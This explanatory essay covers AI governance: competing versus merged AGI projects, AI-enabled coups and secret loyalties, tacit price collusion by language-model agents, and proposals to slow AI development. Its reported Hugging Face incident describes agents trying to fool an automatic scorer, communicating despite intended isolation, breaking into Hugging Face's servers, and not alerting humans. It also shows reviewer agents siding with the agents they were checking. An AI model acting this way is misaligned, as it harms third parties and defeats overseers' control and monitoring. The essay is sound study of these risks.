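Shirking is a particular danger in the cases where redundancy should help most. Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little under the best-shot rule, because one person's effort can make everyone else's unnecessary. The shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can make up for another person's neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this pattern in experiments. If any one AI developer could contain the others' accidents,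 each might leave the expensive preparation to the others.

Overcompensation could cancel the benefit of having several developers. When all five developers must fail and a fifth of the risk is shared, the total risk is 0.4%. If confidence in the backups led every developer to accept five times as much risk, each would have a 10% chance of losing control and the total risk would rise to 2%, the same as for one careful developer.

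### When one mistaken developer can act alone

Adding developers can increase the danger even if none of them is careless or greedy. Suppose five developers who all want what is best for the world must each judge whether it is safe to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing them would be disastrous, but each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If any of them can publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This chance rises with the number of developers who can act alone, because it takes only one who misjudges the danger, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

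If publication required a majority of the five developers to agree, the chance of disaster would fall below 1%. Requiring unanimity would lower it further but could block good decisions. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial publication, the group would block it 41% of the time.

A vote helps much less if the developers' mistakes have a common source. If all five rely on the same evaluation, and it is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of disaster is 10% whether they act alone or vote. The curse also applies mainly to actions that others cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights. A company can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

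### One target or many?

Theft resembles a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one copy of a dangerous model. If each of five projects has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. A single project would be safer if its own chance of theft were below 23%.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project could be either more or less secure than several. It would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and probably better help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke more serious attacks, or earlier ones, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones. The government could also provide or require strong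 security at several companies without merging them.

Forethought concludes that the overall effect of merging projects on theft is unclear. It suggests that a single project would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have even more reason to attack this one. Theft from a merged project would also always take the best model available, whereas theft from a company two years behind may do little harm. Forethought's tentative preference for several projects rests mainly on the danger of concentrated power, which is separate from security.

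### What common standards do to shared risk

Common standards can make each developer safer while keeping them separate, and Varian's model shows why such standards may be needed. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's safety depends on the party that gains least from care relative to what care costs it. If costs differ, adding parties tends to make the system less reliable, because a newcomer may have especially high costs of care. Varian finds that strict liability, under which a party pays for a failure however careful it was, does not generally produce enough care in this case. A rule that sets a standard of care and makes any party that falls below it pay for a failure can produce enough.

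If every developer follows the same rules, a mistake in the rules affects them all. Suppose a common standard cuts each developer's risk of failure from 2% to 1% but raises the part that comes from shared causes from 0.4% to 0.6%. The part specific to each developer then falls from 1.6% to 0.4%.

| | Before the standard | After the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for each developer | 2% | 1% |
| Shared part of that risk | 0.4% | 0.6% |
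| Catastrophe if one failure is enough | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| Catastrophe only if all five fail | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The standard removes about two thirds of the danger if one developer's failure is enough, but increases the danger by half if all five must fail, even though it makes every developer safer. With these figures, the standard lowers the total risk unless developers without it could contain more than about 29 of every 30 isolated failures. Anyone who opposes the standard because it makes developers too alike would need to be very confident that developers can contain one another's accidents.

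A standard doesn't have to raise the shared risk. If the five developers already train their models in the same flawed way, requiring them to run a test that can expose the flaw would reduce both the shared risk and each developer's separate risk. A standard that specifies what a developer must demonstrate, but not how, would also be less likely to introduce a new shared flaw than one that prescribes a single method.

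## Would a single project put too much power in one place?

A merged AGI project could avoid every accident and still do enormous harm, because a system that works perfectly does whatever its controllers want. The people who ran the only such project might gain more power than any government has had, and perhaps nobody else could take it back. Better engineering would not remove this political danger.

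The case for merging is still strong. In the earlier example with two firms, a merger cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 5%. A single project would also control the chips and staff that rival companies now divide among themselves. That could give it a longer lead over foreign competitors, and it could use part of that lead to work on safety. Oversight would be simpler too, because inspectors would have one set of training runs to watch, and a president who wanted a pause would have to persuade one management team instead of five. A reader replying to Forethought's analysis of a single Western project added that such a project could stop to study an early sign of scheming before building a more powerful system.

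### One decision-maker at the highest level

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, named the extreme case a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. One could also arise without a government, if a single self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere. A singleton could contain many groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does.

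Any singleton, meaning a world order with no rivals at the top, can solve global coordination problems, including arms races. If rivalry is what makes AI dangerous, a singleton removes the cause. Bostrom also suggests that a singleton set up in advance might share wealth more fairly than one that emerged when a state or small group suddenly pulled ahead.

Bostrom's main worry is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Today, competitors can overtake a badly governed country, its people can emigrate, foreign technology can reach it, neighbours can invade, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. None of these corrections would work against a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance were good enough. Bostrom proposes that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it, but that protection would last only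 as long as the singleton wanted it to.

Merging the American AI companies would not by itself create a singleton, because China and every other government would still exist. The merged project might become one later, if recursive self-improvement gave it a lead nobody could close.

### CERN, Intelsat and an international project

People who want one project but don't want one country to control it often propose an international one. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. CERN shows that governments can share research that would be too expensive for most of them alone. But it also publishes its results, which would be dangerous for a project that needed to keep secret how to build a superhuman machine.

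Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) objects to both models on the grounds that people would use AGI mainly for commerce rather than war or science. It prefers Intelsat, the international organisation that set up and owned a global network of communications satellites.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty with nine founding members. They are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that had agreed to stop training frontier models. The remaining 23% would be for sale to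 other countries and to companies, but companies would get no vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights and have access to kill switches at the data centres. The other founders could therefore shut the project down if an American president tried to take it over.

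The voting rule is a weaker check on the United States than it appears. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. The founders' separate agreement would then be the only check left. The draft's examples of major decisions also leave out the speed of development, so the United States might be able to accelerate the project by itself.

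Forethought tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option. Its reservations include slow, poor decision-making and a greater concentration of power than with well-regulated private companies.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's earlier analysis, from 2024, considers a plan in which the US government merges the Western AGI projects or shuts down all but the leading one.

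Merging domestic AI companies into a single project would end the race between them, but Forethought expects this to help less than one might think. Teams within the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies. A merger would also end the useful competition that leads companies to scrutinise their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

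Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead over China and so allow the United States to slow down later. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or by trying harder to steal the model. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause when pausing mattered most. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that any believable attempt to build an all-powerful system gives other military powers a reason to strike before the system is finished.

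It isn't clear that a merged project would be faster. One reader of the analysis argued that fusion research slowed drastically after governments concentrated their money on a single design. Another replied that progress was slow because fusion is hard, and that this difficulty also led to central control. If merging did slow AI down, some advocates of pacing would count that as a benefit. Forethought answered that bureaucracy slows both useful and dangerous work, and makes a project less competent at both.

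On checks and balances, the analysis argues more firmly against merging. Rival developers have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good models at competitive prices, which makes their customers more capable. A single project could keep its best system for itself and sell a weaker one at a high price. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, because a president can supervise one project far more closely than five.

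Rules could replace some of these checks. A government could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But the same government could repeal these rules. With competition, a company that stops selling its best model loses customers even if no official intervenes.

Forethought concludes that merging into a single project is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power, but stresses that it is very unsure. The conclusion could be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond, if several companies could not protect their models from theft, or if regulation failed to restrain the companies. Forethought expects the quality of either arrangement to matter more than the choice between them. One of its researchers, who had become more worried about racing, later told a commenter that two projects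 were probably better than either one or six. Someone with that view could support the mergers that reduce six projects to two but oppose the final merger into one.

Forethought disagrees with some people who consider the question pointless because they expect rising costs to force a merger anyway. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also get involved through contracts and partnerships, as they do with arms manufacturers.

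### Power without outside pressure

Critics have compared a single AGI project to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which offers immense power and corrupts even those who want to use it well. The comparison rests on the observation that most people behave decently partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. An organisation that no longer needed customers, voters or allies would escape much of that pressure. Its staff would learn to keep bad news from its leaders, and ambitious people would compete to join them.

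Even well-meaning leaders would have a reason to keep their power. If they gave some of it away, they could not get it back, but if they kept it for another year, they could still give it away later. They might reason the same way the next year. Even if they governed kindly, everyone else would depend on their permission, as a slave does under a gentle master.

Three projects would restore some of the pressure. They would have to compete for customers, and customers with capable AI of their own could demand evidence that a developer's systems were not secretly loyal to the developer. If one project abused its position, the other two could cut it off. But three projects are few enough that their leaders could collude, for instance by agreeing to keep the best systems for themselves. And if all three needed one official's licence to operate, that official would hold much of the power.

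### Coups that need few accomplices

Even dictators rely on soldiers to obey, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the electricity running. When enough of these people refuse, the ruler falls. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because AI systems could do the work of people who might refuse.

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems replace all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90%. Real accomplices don't decide independently. Soldiers, for example, watch what other soldiers do, and some large coups have succeeded for that reason. Even so, a plot is far more likely to stay secret when it needs fewer people.

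This assumes the AI systems obey the plotters. A developer could train systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including its own chief executive and the president. But someone inside the company might give the systems a secret loyalty, a tendency to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone.

Forethought expects a single project to make such a coup easier, because no rival would have a comparable system to resist with and fewer independent experts could discover a secret loyalty. But competition also adds risk, because a chief executive in a close race can more easily excuse skipping the checks that would reveal one.

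After a successful coup, the rulers' values could become permanent, an outcome that people who study the long-term future call lock-in. Dictatorships have often weakened when the dictator died and the successors disagreed. AI systems would not age or change their goals, so they could enforce the same instructions for centuries.

Lock-in could do harm even if the people responsible meant well. If a committee of respected people had fixed the world's laws permanently in 1700, they might well have preserved slavery and denied women the vote. Later generations could correct these wrongs because no one in 1700 had the power to make the laws permanent. A group that fixed today's values would probably preserve mistakes it could not yet see.

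To avoid this, Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But by then the project might be the most powerful organisation on earth. Smaller members would have much less bargaining power five years after AGI than before it.

### What if nobody stays in control?

All these worries assume that some people remain in control of AI. One reader, objecting to Forethought, argued that if AI systems are likely to take over, the number of projects matters much less than whether the first one to succeed is safe. A cautious monopoly might then be worth its political dangers.

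Let a be the chance that people lose control of AI, and p the chance that a small group permanently seizes power if people keep control. The chance of one disaster or the other is a + (1 − a)p. Suppose merging several projects into one cuts a by 30% but raises p from 5% to 10%. Whether merging lowers the total risk then depends on the starting value of a, and the table gives the total for three such values.

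| Chance of losing control with several projects | Total risk, several projects | Total risk, one project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 41.5% |

On these invented figures, a single project is safer if the chance of losing control exceeds about 16%. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which helps explain why it leans towards several projects. Someone who accepted all its political arguments but put the risk at 50% would favour a single project.

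The result also depends on how much merging reduces the chance of losing control. If it reduced that chance by only 10%, perhaps because China sped up in response, the break-even point would rise to about 36%. If it didn't reduce the chance at all, several projects would be safer at any starting value.

The two dangers may also be connected. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters who relied on AI to seize power would have to trust it, and would have few people left to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. So if a single project makes coups more likely, it could lose some of the safety gained by ending the race.

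The comparison treats both disasters as equally bad, which not everyone would accept. If a permanent human dictatorship were half as bad as losing control to AI, the break-even point would fall to about 8%. Forethought replied to its critic that it isn't obvious which kind of dictatorship would be worse, and that some human ones could be worse than extinction.

### Spreading the technology widely

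Other people would instead spread advanced AI as widely as possible. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* makes this case with an incident from 2026, when Anthropic adopted a policy that could quietly degrade its product's answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. The essay objects that a private company assumed the decision was its to make. A company with no competitors would have had less reason to reverse the policy.

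The essay proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons, where scientists could work on frontier models without joining a private company. Its precedent is the internet. Early telecommunications companies had strong incentives to build closed networks, but a few engineers kept the basic protocols open, and whole industries grew on them. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* argues for spreading the technology on economic grounds, because most of the benefit from AI will come from the many businesses and public services that find uses for it, and they will find fewer if a handful of companies control what they need.

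Foresight Institute expects wide distribution of AI to make the world safer, because many AI systems could restrain any one that misbehaved. Its model is the US Constitution, whose framers set institutions against one another and accepted that this would slow government down. But the framers could count on a president needing thousands of people to carry out an order, and AI could weaken that protection. A balance among AI systems would also fail if one of them could do irreparable damage before the others responded.

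How much is lost by distributing AI widely depends on what is distributed. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* distinguishes between concentration in developing AI, in providing it as a service, and in controlling it. One project could train the models, for example, while many companies adapted and sold them. Under a proposal in the discussion of Forethought's analysis, a central project would do only the first stage of training, safety tests, and the work these required, while more than five companies would turn the results into products. This would avoid a race to train larger models, and the central project could not sell to the public or lobby.

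A commenter on the distinction doubted that such an arrangement would last, because whoever controls development can cut off everyone else's access. This is a serious weakness, since the central project would gain most from breaking the rules when its models were most powerful. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Those competitors would then still have working models if the leader cut off their access.

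Publishing the weights for everyone to download would protect access better still, since no company or government could take it away. But if researchers later discovered that a model could help a small group build a biological weapon, they could not recall the copies, and users could remove the developer's safeguards. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* accepts that advanced AI could help people develop such weapons, and that an open commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. It suggests that a smaller budget could push researchers towards safety methods that the companies had overlooked. But researchers could not make anyone who had already downloaded a model use those methods.

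## What happens when AI systems cooperate with one another?

People who favor wide distribution of advanced AI hope that AI systems will keep one another in check, which assumes that the systems will behave as rivals. But people also want AI systems to cooperate, because the systems increasingly share markets, roads and computer networks.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of AI systems can fail. These are miscoordination, where systems with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where systems with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where systems cooperate when people wanted them to compete. Making AI systems better at cooperating could therefore prevent the first two failures but make collusion easier.

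### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Suppose two drones are looking for a lost hiker, and each has time to search one of two valleys before dark. There is a 60% chance that the hiker is in the northern valley. If the drones can't communicate and each picks the likelier valley, both go north and they find the hiker 60% of the time. If each tossed a coin instead, they would find the hiker 75% of the time, and if they agreed to split up, they would find the hiker every time. Two copies of the same program are especially prone to choosing the same valley because they reason identically.

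As an example of conflict, suppose two fishing companies each use an AI agent to decide how much to catch in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they leave grow by half before the next season, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. They could take about 33 tonnes between them every season, giving each company about 167 tonnes over ten seasons. If each agent expects the other to take the fish first, they empty the lake in one season and get 50 tonnes each.

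Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents can come into conflict even when each is aligned with its owner, because the owners' interests may diverge. In a military crisis, the fear of moving second could lead to escalation, and they note that groups of AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tests language models in a market that illustrates collusion. Four sellers each make a similar product at a cost of 1 per unit. If they compete, the price settles at 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If they all charge 2.05, as a monopolist owning all four would, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so each has an incentive to undercut the others.

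The threat of a price war can remove that temptation. If the other three respond by competing for two rounds, the undercutter gains 0.14 once and then loses 0.12 twice. All four can therefore keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI companies hold back from racing for much the same reason. Unlike collusion on prices, which costs customers money, that restraint could protect everyone else.

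### High prices without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and the researchers did not mention collusion or tell either agent that its competitor was also a program. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level.

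Small differences in the instructions affected how high prices rose. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with an instruction that repeated that profit was important, and 21 times with one that mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both produced high prices, but the instruction about profit produced higher ones and brought the firms' total profit close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily give that instruction without intending to fix prices.

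Each agent wrote notes to itself between rounds. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The researchers also found high prices with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

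Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms could each sell two products, and their agents divided the market without being told to. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply.

Lee also cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in areas with only two stations. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, but the study covered pricing software in general, and language models may behave differently.

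High prices don't prove that programs have learned to threaten one another. Economists dispute whether earlier learning programs colluded or just hadn't tried enough low prices. In Lee's mixed markets, once the market had settled, the model that had led prices upwards responded to only about one in five new undercuts, which is a weak deterrent. The cause of high prices makes no difference to customers, but it affects what to expect outside markets, because a program that merely failed to try a lower price may be unable to strike a bargain over anything else.

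### Could AI systems keep one another honest?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can readily prevent collusion among question-answering AI systems, even superintelligent ones, and can therefore use them to work on AI safety. Suppose one system designs the software for a power station and several others look for flaws in it. A deliberate flaw gets through only if every inspector misses it or keeps quiet. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts Drexler's argument, asks what would make collusion "a losing strategy" for even the most self-interested superintelligence.

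Rewarding AI systems for exposing collusion can make collusion a losing strategy. Suppose n systems could gain G in total from a scheme that harms people, and any of them could get a reward R by exposing it. They will all keep it secret only if each system's share is worth more than R, so G must be more than nR. If R is 5, two systems would keep quiet about a scheme worth more than 10, but twenty would do so only if it was worth more than 100. Mistrust makes collusion harder still. If each of the twenty thinks there is a 50% chance of getting nothing because another system exposes the scheme, G must be more than 200.

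The calculation assumes that the systems have different goals. A reward tempts a system to report a scheme only if the system values the reward more than the scheme's outcome. If all twenty want the same outcome, each gets its full value rather than a share, whichever system brings it about. They would then keep quiet about any scheme worth more than 5 to each of them, however many systems there were.

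Different goals make betrayal possible but don't guarantee it. In Fish and colleagues' study, each agent worked for its own firm and could have taken customers from the other, but both firms earned more by keeping prices high. Agents can also cooperate when the gains are unequal. Of the three models that colluded in Lee's mixed markets, the one that raised prices most earned the least.

Drexler's argument is also stronger if the systems have separate origins. Copies of one model share their training and so many of their dispositions. A copy can predict another's actions by working out what it would do itself, so copies may settle on a joint plan with little or no communication. Their shared flaws also make them bad at checking one another.

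Lee tested whether using models from different developers prevents price collusion, with cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT none. GPT's prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away, so customers did not benefit from its failure to capture that profit.

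Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from how Gemini and its partners each behaved in single-model markets. Markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

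Collusion between AI agents seems to depend more on how the agents differ than on which company made their models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient agents kept prices high, and that introducing differences between agents weakened this effect, but a difference in model size alone did not. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger set a high price and the smaller followed. Requiring competing firms to use different AI suppliers might therefore not prevent collusion.

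Even AI systems with different goals and origins will collude if they can find a deal that benefits them more than reporting would. People can make such deals harder to keep. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, the agents met 300 times and saw every price, so each could punish the other for undercutting. Two inspectors that met only once, kept no memory of each other and could not see each other's answers would have no such way to enforce a deal.

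Sceptics answer that very capable systems would find ways to make deals that people had not foreseen. They might, for example, inspect each other's code to check that a promise was binding. People could not take part in such a deal and would probably be its victims. Drexler's supporters reply that this shows only that some systems could collude, and that people can choose which systems to build and what each can see. Neither side has proved its case. Some who find Drexler's argument convincing for large, varied groups still expect two superintelligent systems to collude if nothing else constrains them.

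A successful scheme might also be worth more to the systems than any reward people could offer for exposing it. If twenty systems could seize everything on earth and divide it equally, the reward would have to exceed a twentieth of everything on earth. If the scheme had only a 1% chance of success, one two-thousandth would be enough. That is still an enormous sum, and the systems would also have to trust people to pay it.

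Rewarding reports would also encourage false ones. Suppose one interaction in 1,000 involves collusion and the inspectors catch every case, but they also wrongly report collusion in 1% of the other interactions. About ten in every eleven reports would then be false. People would need a way to check reports without relying on the same inspectors. Systems that gained by accusing one another might also refuse to cooperate when people needed them to.

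### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

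OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them apart. Many of the tasks could not be completed by the permitted method, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could use. Others found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

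By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned work, handed unfinished projects to successors and developed rules for vetoing one another's plans. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results could help the rest. One agent promised to do this but then hesitated. When another agent pressed it to keep its word, it reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go".

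The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. The agents were looking for information there about how the scorer worked. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

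The agents also did not need the attack to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed.

METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But no agent warned a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so. Some saw no obvious way to alert a human and didn't look for one, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

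This is discouraging for anyone who expects AI systems to report one another, but it is not a fair test of Drexler's proposal. About 95% of the agents ran one internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, both made by OpenAI. They were all working on tasks from the same test, where one agent's success did not hurt the others and a general method of cheating would have helped them all. Nobody had offered a reward for reporting, so R was zero. The incident is therefore much better evidence of how near-copies behave when their interests coincide than of how rivals with separate origins would behave.

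The incident does show that keeping agents apart is harder than it sounds. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but shared infrastructure let them communicate. A safeguard that depends on inspectors being unable to communicate could fail in the same way.

The cooperation may not have been entirely spontaneous. Nobody told the agents to work together in this test, but a researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases. METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour. According to OpenAI, agents had also used improvised message boards in training since May. The agents in this test may have been repeating a learned habit, in which case agents trained differently might have ignored the board.

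Cooperation seems to have made the agents more capable. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It also noticed no free-riding. But the agents sometimes miscoordinated. One asked for vetoes on a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead when nobody objected. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. By the end of the period under investigation, the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

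The agents were trying to pass a test, and the incident does not show that they were plotting against people in general. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from humans. They still broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails on its released products would have identified the activity as unsafe. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could examine, and it could remove non-public information from what they published.

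The investigation depended on AI systems checking other AI systems. There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to make clear that an attacker had disguised malicious code as a harmless change. When METR asked another for a second opinion, it replied that the first reviewer might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the attacker's actions. METR did not catch its reviewers lying, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had lied.

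## Can competing companies agree to slow down without forming a cartel?

In September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down together because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. His request immediately raised a legal problem. Rivals who agree to produce less are usually forming a cartel, a group that restricts competition for its members' benefit, and cartels are among the offences that competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) punishes most severely.

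### From a petition to a plan

The 2026 attempt began in July with *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They made no promises about their own work, so there were none to check or break.

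Their personal comments show how much the statement left open. John Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao wanted the race itself to slow down. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, wanted American support for the sake of the free world's liberties. Edward Hughes of Inherent wanted time to understand how AI changes society. What they wanted might take anywhere from a few meetings, in Schulman's case, to years, in Hughes's.

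Amodei's essay of 12 September turned the request into a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would verify its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

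The legal problem arises when companies agree with one another. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests that an agreement could use checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety tests before going further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Evaluators could detect a breach but would have no power to punish it, so unless a government stepped in, the company would face only bad publicity and retaliation from its rivals.

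Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, according to Scripps News. Zuckerberg preferred to rely on customers, although his chief scientist had signed the July statement. The supporters differed over antitrust law. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

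### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs*.

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will also check it. An independent committee of the company's board will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

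The accord establishes no common government auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legal duty. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter rules later. The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

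Officials and the companies set dates on 3 December, according to CNA. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. None of these steps limits how fast a company develops its models. That helps explain why Zuckerberg, who rejects an industry-wide slowdown, could call the accord "a significant positive step".

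### Two proposals on one day

Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking a voluntary promise is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On 30 November he proposed five principles for a law that would bind every frontier developer.

Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A company with a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. An authority could extend this wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. The fifth principle would allow the government to block the training or use of a model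 whose capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The accord lacks the power to block a model as a sanction. Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules, and people harmed by a model could still sue a developer that had met every requirement. Some critics found this too weak. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that Representative Greg Casar told his followers he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

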